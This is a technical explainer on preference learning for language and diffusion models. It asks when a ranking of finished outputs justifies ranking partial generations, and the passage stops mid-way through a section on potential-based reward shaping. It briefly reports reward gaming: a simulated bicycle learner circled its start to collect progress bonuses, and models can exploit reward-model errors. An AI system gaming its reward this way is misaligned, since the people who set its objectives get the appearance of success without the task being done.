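# When a preference over finished outputs justifies preferences over partial generations

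## How outputs are built step by step and how models learn from comparisons

Preference learning trains a generative model on comparisons. A person compares two answers to the same request, or two pictures made from the same description, and marks the better one. Training then makes outputs like the preferred one more likely and outputs like the other less likely. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) lists GPT-4, Claude and Gemini among the systems trained this way.

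People normally compare finished outputs, such as complete texts, images or plans. But models build their outputs in small steps, and a good deal of training and search happens at those steps. To reward a single word or abandon a half-made picture, a developer needs some ranking of partial generations, the states before the output is complete. The comparisons don't contain one, so developers usually borrow the ranking of the finished outputs, though it is far from obvious when this is justified.

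### Text as a chain of tokens

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It takes in the prompt and whatever text exists so far, assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and draws one. The new token joins the text, and the cycle repeats until the model draws a special token that ends the answer. If $c$ is the prompt and $y=(y_1,\dots,y_T)$ the finished answer, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

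$$\pi(y\mid c)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid c,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before position $t$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so any training signal on $\log\pi(y\mid c)$ splits into one term per token.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, has standard terms for such processes. A state is the situation before a decision, an action is the decision, a policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state, and a reward is a number that measures success. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) applies these terms to text. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model. The next state is the old one with the new token added to the end, so all the randomness is in the choice of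 token. Each state contains its complete history, and later tokens can't erase earlier ones, so a clumsy first sentence remains in the finished essay.

### Images as a chain of denoising steps

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes two opposite processes. The first turns an image into noise and needs no learning. At each step, a program shrinks the pixel values slightly and adds a little random noise, until nothing recognisable remains. A neural network learns to reverse this process. During training, it receives a noisy image and predicts the noise in it, which amounts to estimating the clean image. Generation starts from pure noise. At each step, the program computes the network's estimate of the clean image, moves part of the way toward it, and adds a small amount of fresh noise. The original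 design typically needs 1,000 steps, though later samplers need far fewer.

Early steps set the image's global structure and late steps add the fine detail. Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, explain that natural images carry most of their energy in broad shapes, whereas the noise is equally strong at every scale, so broad shapes emerge from the noise first. While the noise is still heavy, the network's best guess is an average over all the clean images that might lie behind it, so it looks blurry.

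Denoising can also be described in terms of states and actions. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner et al., 2023) introduced a version in which the state consists of the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image $x_t$, and the action is the next, slightly less noisy image $x_{t-1}$. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it equals the score of the finished image $x_0$. Working with individual steps is practical because each one is a draw from a Gaussian distribution whose centre the network computes, so its probability is easy to calculate exactly. The probability of the finished image is hard to calculate because it requires adding up the probabilities of every path of noisy images that could have led to it.

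Many image generators now use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the starting noise completely determines the image, so there is no random action to reinforce. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) therefore replaces the deterministic sampler with a random one that keeps the same distribution of noisy images at every moment. *GARDO* (2025) applies the same state-and-action description to diffusion and flow models.

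Text generation appends each new token without changing earlier ones, whereas image denoising overwrites its earlier results. This difference is easy to miss when both processes have the same formal description. Savani and colleagues give the example of an object that takes on the wrong colour early in denoising and the right colour later, so the finished image shows no trace of the mistake.

Both processes can also be described much more coarsely, as a single choice of a complete output given the prompt. This description, called a contextual bandit, has no intermediate states. Most of the theory of learning from comparisons is about contextual bandits.

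### From a comparison to a trained model

Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset, compare two complete responses, rate one as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, and justify the choice in a sentence or two. They can also mark both responses as invalid. In the other common arrangement, which Wang and colleagues describe, labellers rank four to nine answers to the same prompt, and the developers break the ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

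To turn such labels into numbers, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It supposes that each output has a hidden score $r(c,y)$ and that the chance of one output beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid c)=\frac{e^{r(c,y_1)}}{e^{r(c,y_1)}+e^{r(c,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(c,y_1)-r(c,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Suppose answer B has a score of 2 and answer A has a score of 1. The model then predicts that people choose B with probability $\sigma(1)\approx 0.73$. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. Comparisons can therefore determine the differences between scores for a prompt, but not their absolute level.

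A reward model is a neural network that learns these scores. It is usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a complete answer. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(c,y_w)-r(c,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the winner, $y_l$ the loser, and the average runs over the dataset. Each pair pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, with a force of $1-\sigma(\text{gap})$. If the winner already leads by 1, the force is about 0.27; if it trails by 1, the force is 0.73. The number that comes out is an outcome reward, a score for a finished output only. A step reward, by contrast, is a number for one token, one reasoning step or one denoising step, and nothing in this loss produces one.

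The next stage uses the scores to change the generator. Simply maximising the reward would be unwise, since the reward model is accurate only on outputs similar to those it learned from, and the generator might collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the generator as it was before this stage:

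$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid c)}\big[r(c,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's own outputs. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes it.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took as their starting point:

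$$\pi^*(y\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid c)\,e^{r(c,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(c)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid c)\,e^{r(c,y)/\beta}$$

To see why, substitute this $\pi^*$ into the objective. The objective becomes $\beta\log Z(c)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$. (The quantity $\beta\log Z(c)$ is the soft value of the prompt, a notion that becomes important once partial generations enter.)

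The optimal model reweights the reference probabilities by the exponential of the reward divided by $\beta$. If the earlier answers A and B, with scores of 1 and 2, are the only possible answers, and the reference model produces A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, then the optimal model produces B about 40 per cent of the time with $\beta=1$, 65 per cent with $\beta=0.5$ and 23 per cent with $\beta=5$. A small $\beta$ lets the reward dominate, which also makes it easier for the model to exploit errors in the reward.

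Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and their co-authors solved the formula above for the reward:

$$r(c,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c)$$

The sum $Z(c)$ runs over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley–Terry needs only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss in which the generator's own probabilities play the part of the reward:

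$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid c)}\right)\right]$$

In the example with $\beta=1$, the optimal model roughly doubles the probability of B, from 0.20 to 0.405, and cuts that of A from 0.80 to 0.595. The two log-ratios differ by $0.70-(-0.30)=1$, which is the original gap in scores and confirms the algebra. Every quantity in this derivation refers to whole answers.

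### One label, many steps

Training has to use a label on the whole answer to change the model's single-step probabilities. In DPO, the logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over tokens, so the update is too. Wang and colleagues calculate the multiplier on each token. It is $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$ for every token of the winner, where $\hat r$ is the log-ratio reward from the loss, and the negative of this for every token of the loser. Within an answer, the multiplier is the same for tokens in good and bad sentences.

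Similarly, when training uses a separate reward model, the learned reward arrives only with the last token, but the algorithm estimates values and makes its updates token by token. Rafailov, Hejna and their co-authors call this "an interesting contradiction". In image models, Black and colleagues' method multiplies the update for every denoising step by the score of the final image.

A model can learn from a single score applied to every step of an output. When it generates many fresh outputs and learns from all of them, the average update points in the right direction, because helpful steps appear more often in outputs that score well and undeserved credit averages out. Label inheritance, which gives every partial generation the win or loss of the output it led to, relies on the considerably stronger claim that each partial generation on the way to the winner was better than its counterpart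 on the way to the loser. Two cases cast doubt on that claim.

A reader compares two essays on the same subject. The first has a muddled opening paragraph but ends with an excellent argument, while the second opens crisply and trails off. The reader prefers the first because of its ending. If both essays are cut after the opening paragraph, label inheritance still ranks the first higher, even though the second has the better opening paragraph. It may be more appropriate to judge an opening by how likely it is to lead to a good essay, but that likelihood depends on the continuation policy, meaning the model or procedure that writes the rest, and a comparison of two finished essays does not establish it.

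The image case comes from *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024). For the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog", the preferred image has the better layout but the poorer detail, with the cat's leg fused into the dog's body. Layout forms early and detail late, so the label is plausible for the early steps and misleading for the late ones, the reverse of the essay case. The frequency of such conflicts is unknown. Liang and colleagues found theirs by inspecting images by hand and consider the rate hard to measure.

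At least four kinds of methods go from preferences over finished outputs to preferences over partial generations. Some train image models on denoising steps, giving each step the label of the final image, which Lai and colleagues call a "natural" extension. Others score tokens. *TokenRatio* (2026), for example, assumes a Bradley–Terry model at every position and favours the winner's next token over the loser's. Process reward models score text prefixes or reasoning steps, not only final answers. Search procedures keep several partial generations at once, extend those with high scores and discard the rest before they are finished.

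## What it can mean to prefer one partial generation to another

All these methods rank partial generations, but they don't all need the same ranking. People can judge a finished answer as it stands, but a partial generation matters mostly for what it may turn into, so calling one prefix better than another could mean several things. Six of these meanings are worth distinguishing because they can lead to different rankings of the same pair.

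### Six readings

Let $s$ be a partial generation, $y$ any finished output that can grow out of it, and $r(y)$ the outcome reward of that output.

We can judge a partial generation $s$ by the highest reward among its completions, $\max_y r(y)$. This suits someone who can search the completions and keep the best one. Planning programs often use an upper bound on this maximum. We can also judge $s$ by the lowest reward among its completions, $\min_y r(y)$, which suits someone who must avoid failure.

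The value of $s$ is the expected outcome reward when a stated continuation policy $\mu$ writes the rest:

$$V^{\mu}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu(\cdot\mid s)}\big[r(y)\big]$$

The soft value belongs to training with a penalty for distance from the reference model:

$$V_\beta(s)=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big]$$

For an empty prefix this is $\beta\log Z(c)$, the soft value of the prompt. The exponential gives extra weight to high-scoring completions. When $\beta$ is very large, the soft value approaches the ordinary value under the reference model, and when $\beta$ is close to zero, it approaches the score of the best completion. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) show in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that if a generator draws each next token with probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{V_\beta/\beta}$, where $V_\beta$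 is evaluated at the resulting prefix, its finished outputs follow exactly the optimal distribution for the penalised objective.

The win chance compares two prefixes directly. Draw one completion of each at random and ask how often the first prefix's completion is the better one, counting ties as half:

$$W(s,s')=P\big(r(y)>r(y')\big)+\tfrac12\,P\big(r(y)=r(y')\big)$$

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that label inheritance estimates the probability that a random completion of one prefix beats a random completion of another. Preferences based on this probability can form a cycle, which a single score per prefix can't reproduce. Suppose prefix C has three equally likely completions worth 2, 4 and 9, prefix D has 1, 6 and 8, and prefix E has 3, 5 and 7. Then C beats D, D beats E, and E beats C, each with probability 5/9,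 although all three prefixes have an average value of 5.

Finally, a person may judge the step by itself, asking whether the sentence is clear or the deduction valid, whatever comes afterwards. This differs from the advantage of a step, which is how much the step raises or lowers the value of the state it starts from. For example, a correct lemma that turns out to be useless is a sound step with an advantage of about zero.

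Economists faced a similar problem when ranking sets of options. In *Ranking Sets of Objects*, Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) show that the ranking depends on how an option is picked from the set. Suppose a person prefers $x$ to $y$. If the pick is random, the set $\{x,y\}$ is worse than $x$ alone and better than $y$ alone. If the person picks, the set is as good as $x$ alone. A person who expects the worst considers the set no better than $y$ alone. With partial generations, the continuation policy picks the finished output, and it may resemble a lottery or a competent agent.

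### One pair of prefixes, six answers

Suppose a language model is solving a math problem. Prefix A opens with a clever substitution that the model usually gets wrong, so its completions score 10 with probability 0.2 and 0 with probability 0.8. Prefix B opens with a routine method, and its completions score 5 or 6 with equal probability.

The best completion favours A, by 10 to 6, and the worst favours B, by 5 to 0. The values are

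$$V(A)=0.2\times10+0.8\times0=2,\qquad V(B)=0.5\times6+0.5\times5=5.5$$

A completion of A wins only if it is the 10, which happens one time in five, so the win chance is 0.2. For the soft value with $\beta=1$,

$$V_1(A)=\log(0.2\,e^{10}+0.8)\approx8.4,\qquad V_1(B)=\log(0.5\,e^{6}+0.5\,e^{5})\approx5.6$$

With $\beta=5$, the same formula gives about 4.1 for A and 5.5 for B. The two values are equal near $\beta=3$. If the reference model starts with A and B equally often, the optimal model starts with A about 94 per cent of the time for $\beta=1$ and about 43 per cent for $\beta=5$. The strength of the training penalty therefore determines which prefix training should encourage, even though it has nothing to do with anyone's opinion of the two prefixes.

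The scores don't determine how good the step is in itself. A mathematician might well admire the substitution and find the routine method dull, or think the substitution reckless.

Two changes to the example show how easily the rankings can shift. In the first, a stronger model writes the rest and finds the best solution nine times in ten. In the second, the original model writes the rest, but the best solution scores 100 instead of 10.

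| Reading | B | A | A with the stronger model | A with 100 in place of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best completion | 6 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Worst completion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value | 5.5 | 2 | 9 | 20 |
| Soft value, β = 1 | 5.6 | 8.4 | 9.9 | 98.4 |
| Soft value, β = 5 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 9.5 | 92.0 |
| Chance of beating a completion of B | – | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

(The soft values in the stronger-model column take that model as the reference.)

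The stronger model reverses the ranking by value, even though the prefixes and the scores of the outputs stay the same. A has the higher win chance once the model finds the 10 more than half the time, but it has the higher value only once that rate exceeds 55 per cent.

Some researchers regard this dependence on the continuation policy as a defect. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) compare two prefixes. The reference model completes the first to an output worth 6 or one worth −6, with equal probability, while the second always leads to an output worth 4. The prefixes' expected values are 0 and 4, so the prefix that can lead to the best output gets the lower score. Rashid, Wu and colleagues object that it makes little sense to improve the reference model with scores that depend on its weaknesses. They propose scoring a prefix by its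 best completion.

That seems right if the final system can find the best completion. If it can't, the score rewards openings that the system will complete badly, as the original model does with prefix A. The appropriate reading depends largely on how much better the final system will be than the present one, which a developer rarely knows in advance.

### Order and size

Changing the 10 to 100 doesn't change the order of the four outputs, but A now has the higher value, 20 to 5.5, while B still has the higher win chance. So even a perfectly accurate ranking of finished outputs can't determine which prefix has the higher value.

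*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) gives an example in which the best action changes while the ranking of outcomes stays the same. An agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with even odds of a prize or a loss of 10. Whether the prize is 9 or 11, everyone ranks the prize above safety and safety above the loss. But the gamble is worth −0.5 on average with a prize of 9 and +0.5 with a prize of 11, so it is the better action only with the larger prize. To learn the relative sizes, one has to ask about lotteries, for example whether a person would accept the gamble.

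*On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) illustrates the difference between ranking options and judging how strongly one is preferred to another. In its example, a young doctor scores five cities as places to work. San Francisco gets 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. Any increasing transformation of these scores preserves her ranking, but it may not preserve her view that going from Boston to San Francisco is a bigger improvement than going from Ann Arbor to Chicago. Multiplying the scores by a positive number and adding a constant preserves both. Many economists distrust such comparisons of improvements because choices between two cities don't reveal them.

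The Bradley–Terry model does extract gaps from comparisons, but it infers their sizes from how consistently people choose, not from how much they care about the difference. If 99 readers in 100 prefer an answer with a typing error corrected, the fitted gap is $\log 99\approx4.6$, which is more than the gap between the 10 and the 6, although few people would risk much for the correction. Large gaps are also hard to estimate. The model predicts that people choose the 10 over the 6 about 98 per cent of the time and the 100 over the 6 practically always, so a dataset would need many judgements of the same pair to tell a 10 from a 100. An average of Bradley–Terry scores therefore isn't obviously the average that a person choosing between two risky prefixes would care about.

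### The argument for transfer

Label inheritance starts from a preference for output $y_w$ over output $y_l$ and infers the same preference between their prefixes. This inference seems to need roughly four premises.

Premise 1: The comparison of the finished outputs is right.

Labels are noisy. If two outputs score 6 and 5, Bradley–Terry predicts that 27 per cent of labels will favour the output scoring 5, and those labels wrongly count every prefix of that output as preferred. More data can average out random mistakes but can't remove a bias that annotators share. If they favour long answers, the prefixes of long answers gain an advantage from the first token on. Even a label that is correct about the whole output can be wrong about some of its steps, as with the picture of the cat and the dog.

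Premise 2: A partial generation is worth what its completions are worth under one fixed continuation policy.

Someone who judges each step on its own merits will reject this premise. A proof that divides by zero and still reaches the right answer contains a bad step, even if the model recovers every time. Those who accept the premise still have to say which policy they mean. The finished outputs in a preference dataset often come from other models, or from an earlier version of the model in training, and each round of training changes the policy again. A prefix ranking that held at the beginning, such as B over A, may be wrong by the end because the model has learned to carry out the substitution.

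Premise 3: The one completion that people saw is typical of its prefix.

In the worked example, one pair in five shows the 10, and label inheritance then records a win for A even though A's value is 3.5 lower. The label contains no information about the other possible completions. Repeated sampling would help, but a typical dataset contains only one or a few completions of each prefix. Rashid and colleagues show how much this can matter in a dataset with three comparisons. The best response beats a mediocre one, and the mediocre one beats two poor ones that share their opening with the best. That opening wins once and loses twice, so a model trained on inherited labels gives it a one-in-three chance of beating the mediocre opening. The premise becomes safer towards the end of a text, because the outcome can vary little when only the last few words are missing.

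Premise 4: The two partial generations are comparable.

Methods that score text prefixes usually compare the first $i$ tokens of one answer with the first $i$ tokens of the other. But after a hundred tokens, one answer may be complete while the other is still restating the question. Rashid and colleagues (2024) pad the shorter answer to the length of the longer one and concede that people find partial texts hard to compare. Noisy images at the same denoising step are easier to match because they contain the same amount of noise. But the two images usually have different histories, so a difference between them reflects all the steps so far, not just the latest one.

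The conclusion follows for the value reading if all four premises hold and "typical" means that each observed completion is close enough to its prefix's value to preserve the order. But the premises are strong, and the third is clearly false for many early prefixes. The premises also seem unlikely to fail independently. For instance, a hard problem makes both labels less reliable and completions more variable.

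### What an ordering does license

Some conclusions about partial generations follow from the order of the outputs alone. The simplest case is dominance, where every completion of one prefix beats every completion of the other. Let $m$ be the reward of the worst completion of the better prefix and $M$ the reward of the best completion of the other, so that $m>M$. Any average of the better prefix's rewards is at least $m$, and any average of the other's is at most $M$. The same bounds hold for the soft value, which also lies between a prefix's lowest and highest rewards. The better prefix therefore ranks higher under all five readings that depend on completions, for every continuation policy, every $\beta$, and every order-preserving transformation of the rewards. The only reading that dominance doesn't settle is the quality of the step in itself.

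Dominance is rare in open-ended writing. A language model gives some probability to almost any next token, so nearly every prefix can still end in nonsense, and most can still recover, for example by continuing with "On reflection, the argument above is wrong". Dominance is more useful where an early mistake is final. If the task forbids the letter "e", a prefix that contains one has already failed, and every successful completion of a prefix without one is better than any completion of the failed prefix. But a prefix without an "e" can still fail later, so strict dominance holds only if the continuation policy reliably avoids the letter.

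When the continuation policy is known, a weaker condition, called stochastic dominance, is enough. Prefix A stochastically dominates prefix B if, for every threshold, A is at least as likely as B to end in an output above it. A's value is then at least as high as B's on every scale that respects the order of the outputs, and its chance of winning against B is at least one half. If the condition fails at some threshold, B's value is higher on a scale that puts nearly all the difference in reward at that threshold. In the worked example, neither prefix dominates the other, because A is more likely to exceed 6 and B is more likely to exceed 4, so changing the size of the best score could reverse which one has the higher value.

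Another route treats an output as a combination of parts. Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, calls a group of attributes preferentially independent of the rest if a person's preference order over changes in that group does not depend on the fixed levels of the others. For an output that consists of an opening and a remainder, the condition is

$$(a,z)\succeq(b,z)\ \text{for one remainder } z\quad\Longrightarrow\quad(a,z')\succeq(b,z')\ \text{for every remainder } z'$$

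If preferential independence holds, one comparison between two essays that differ only in their openings settles which opening is better in general. But the winner and loser in a preference dataset almost never share everything after the opening, so preferential independence allows no conclusion about the openings of the two essays described earlier.

Independence also fails easily in writing. A joke may improve a light essay and spoil a solemn one, and a definition in the first paragraph helps only if the later text uses it. Even when independence holds, the better prefix can have the lower value. Suppose opening $a$ is better than opening $b$ with every remainder. If the continuation policy produced the same mixture of remainders after both, $a$ would stochastically dominate $b$, and value, soft value and win chance would all favour $a$. But a language model's continuation depends on the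 opening, and it may produce worse paragraphs after the better one, perhaps because few texts in its training data begin so well.

With three or more parts, a stronger result is available. Smith and Dyer cite Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook, among other work, for the theorem that an additive score

$$v(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i(x_i)$$

exists if and only if every group of parts is preferentially independent of the remaining parts. In that case each part has a score of its own, and many comparisons can reveal it. A single comparison gives only the sign of a sum, which doesn't show which part earned the win.

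An answer in four parts has 14 groups to check, but a theorem by the economist W. M. Gorman, which Keeney restates, reduces the number of checks needed. If two overlapping groups, neither inside the other, are each preferentially independent, then so are their union, their intersection, the part of each that lies outside the other, and those two outside parts combined. For an answer made of an introduction, an argument, an example and a conclusion, checking the three neighbouring pairs is enough, because repeated use of the theorem covers all 14 groups. Results of this kind assume attributes that vary continuously, such as cost or pollution. Paragraphs don't vary this way, so for text these results can guide what to check but can't guarantee that the other groups are independent.

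### From an order on items to an order on sets

A prefix corresponds to the set of finished outputs it can lead to, so a general rule for comparing prefixes might extend people's ranking of outputs to a ranking of sets. Since the 1970s, economists have studied whether a few sensible principles can do this, and the best-known result is negative.

Geist and Endriss (2014), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, set out the result, which Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg proved in 1984. Start with a finite collection of items in strict order, without ties. The aim is to rank all non-empty sets of items, completely (any two sets can be compared) and transitively, under two axioms:

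- The Gärdenfors principle: adding an item that is better than everything in a set makes the set strictly better, and adding an item that is worse than everything in it makes the set strictly worse.
- Independence: if set $S$ is strictly better than set $T$, and an item $x$ belongs to neither, then $S\cup\{x\}$ is at least as good as $T\cup\{x\}$.

(Many authors call the Gärdenfors principle "dominance", but it differs from the dominance of one prefix over another.) Kannai and Peleg proved that with six or more items no ranking satisfies both axioms, even though both look harmless if chance, with unknown probabilities, will pick one item from the set.

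The proof first shows that the axioms make every set exactly as good as the pair formed by its best and worst items. If we remove the best item from a set of at least three, the remaining set is strictly better than the worst item alone, because we can build it up from that item by adding a better one each time. If we then add the best item back to both, independence implies that the full set is at least as good as the pair. The same argument with the worst item removed and restored shows that the pair is at least as good as the full set.

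Now let six items be numbered from 1 (worst) to 6 (best). Suppose that $\{4\}$ is strictly better than $\{2,5\}$. Adding item 1 to both makes $\{1,4\}$ at least as good as $\{1,2,5\}$. Since only the best and worst items count, $\{1,2,3,4\}$ is at least as good as $\{1,2,3,4,5\}$. But adding item 5 must improve the set, so the supposition is false and $\{2,5\}$ is at least as good as $\{4\}$. Since $\{4\}$ is strictly better than $\{3\}$, so is $\{2,5\}$. Adding item 6 to both makes $\{2,5,6\}$ at least as good as $\{3,6\}$, and since only the best and worst items count, $\{2,3,4,5,6\}$ is at least as good as $\{3,4,5,6\}$. But adding item 2 must make the set worse, so this case also leads to a contradiction.

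There are other results like this one. Geist and Endriss used a computer to search combinations of 20 axioms from the literature and found 84 minimal impossibility theorems for collections of up to eight items.

How much this matters for partial generations depends on which sets must be ranked. Maly (2021), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, shows that the theorem needs both of its demanding conditions, that the ranking cover every set and that it be complete. With six items, leaving out just the set $\{1,2\}$ makes the axioms compatible. They are also compatible if the ranking can be incomplete, for example if one set counts as at least as good as another only when its best item and its worst item are both at least as good. That rule leaves prefixes A and B incomparable, since A has the better best completion and B the better worst one, and this may be the most accurate result an ordering can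 give.

The theorem does not apply to text prefixes. Two prefixes either have no finished text in common or one extends the other, so the same output is never added to two different sets, as the independence axiom supposes. Ranking prefixes by their best completion, and breaking ties by their worst, then satisfies everything the axioms still require. So does the opposite rule, which compares worst completions first and ranks A and B the other way round. Too many rankings of prefixes are therefore consistent with the order of the outputs. With noisy images, the problem is that two of them can in principle lead to exactly the same set of finished pictures, because each random denoising step adds Gaussian noise, which gives every possible next image some probability. Such images differ only in the probabilities of their finished pictures, which a ranking of sets ignores.

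### What people judge when they see a segment

One could avoid these inferences by showing people the unfinished states and asking which they prefer. Researchers in robotics and game playing have long done something close to this by showing a person two short segments of behaviour, each cut from a longer episode, and asking which is better. Most of them assume that people judge each segment by its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. Knox and colleagues doubted this. In one of their illustrations, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't yet hit it, while another car escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return because the scrape is penalised and the approach to the wall hasn't been so far, but most viewers would presumably prefer the escape.

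Their alternative is regret, the amount by which a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. If each action has a certain result, the regret of a segment $\sigma$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(\text{start})-\big(\text{partial return}(\sigma)+V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

where $V^*$ is the value under an optimal continuation policy. A segment of optimal actions has a regret of zero, and the chance of choosing one segment over another follows a logistic curve in the difference between their regrets, as in Bradley–Terry.

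To test the two accounts, the researchers recruited people online and taught them to drive a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move had a small cost that depended on the road surface and on coins or roadblocks. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After the researchers removed people who misunderstood the task, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained. Regret predicted these preferences better than partial return did, with an average prediction loss of 0.57 against 0.62, while guessing had a loss of 0.69. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people's choices still correlated with the change in state value from the start of the segment to the end, with a rank correlation of about 0.3.

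So people seem to look ahead when they judge an unfinished stretch of behaviour. The evidence comes from one simple game, whose participants had already learned the rewards and practised the task, and both accounts left much of the variation unexplained. Still, the choice of account made a considerable practical difference. When data were scarce, reward functions learned under the regret account led to near-optimal driving more often. The partial-return account produced driving worse than random moves unless it was given a second batch of specially chosen pairs.

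For text with a single outcome reward at the end, the two accounts predict very different preferences. Every unfinished prefix has a partial return of zero, so someone who judged by reward so far would be indifferent between A and B. Under an optimal continuation policy, the value of a prefix is the score of its best completion. If 10 is the highest score reachable from the prompt, A has a regret of 0 and B a regret of 4, and the regret model predicts that people choose A about 98 per cent of the time, even though the model that will finish the text fails with A four times in five. This prediction depends on people being able to recognise optimal steps, which Knox and his co-authors expect to be less true where people lack expertise. Most readers probably could not see the best completion of a half-written proof.

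If a developer is wrong about what people judge, the learned numbers don't mean what the developer thinks they mean. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers the case where people judge by regret but the training formula assumes partial return. For each step, the model then learns an advantage under optimal behaviour, which the developer treats as a reward.

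Comparisons of finished outputs can't settle which account is correct. Knox and colleagues point out that the two accounts make identical predictions when both segments begin in the same state, run to the end, and contain no chance events after each action. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) accordingly notes that the usual method for fine-tuning language models can be derived from either account. Finding out how people would rank prefixes therefore requires asking them about prefixes, and the wording of the question may matter. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or its outcome, and that training or interface design can move them from one to the other.

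## Step rewards that leave the ranking of outputs unchanged

A developer may care only about how people compare finished outputs, not how they would rank prefixes, and want step rewards only because a model tends to learn faster from frequent feedback than from one number at the end. In that case, training with the step rewards should favour the same finished outputs as training with the outcome reward. There is an exact condition for this, and for text the proof takes only a few lines.

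### The Bellman equation

The value of a partial generation is an average over all its completions, but we can also calculate it one step at a time. Let $R(s,a,s')$ be the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$. Once steps have rewards of their own, the value of a state under a policy $\pi$ is the expected sum of the rewards still to come, and it satisfies

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^\pi(s')\big],\qquad V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big]$$

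This is the Bellman equation. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value of state $s$ if the next action is $a$ and all later actions follow $\pi$. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of distant rewards. The advantage of an action is $Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$. For an optimal policy, the second equation takes the maximum over actions instead of the average.

For text with a single outcome reward and no discount ($\gamma=1$), the value of a prefix is the average value of the prefixes one token longer, weighted by the model's probabilities. If three tokens can come next, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they lead to prefixes with values of 1, 0.5 and 0, the current prefix has a value of 0.65. The first token then has an advantage of $1 - 0.65 = 0.35$.

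### Potential-based rewards

Bonuses for apparent progress can encourage behaviour that never reaches the goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts a 1998 experiment in which a program was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The experimenters rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. In Klassen's simpler version, each move has a reward of $-1$, reaching the goal earns 100, and every move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. A move forward and a move back together earn $(3-1)-1=1$, so riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal.

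The remedy of Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, is to take back for a retreat whatever the advance earned. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and add its change to the reward:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

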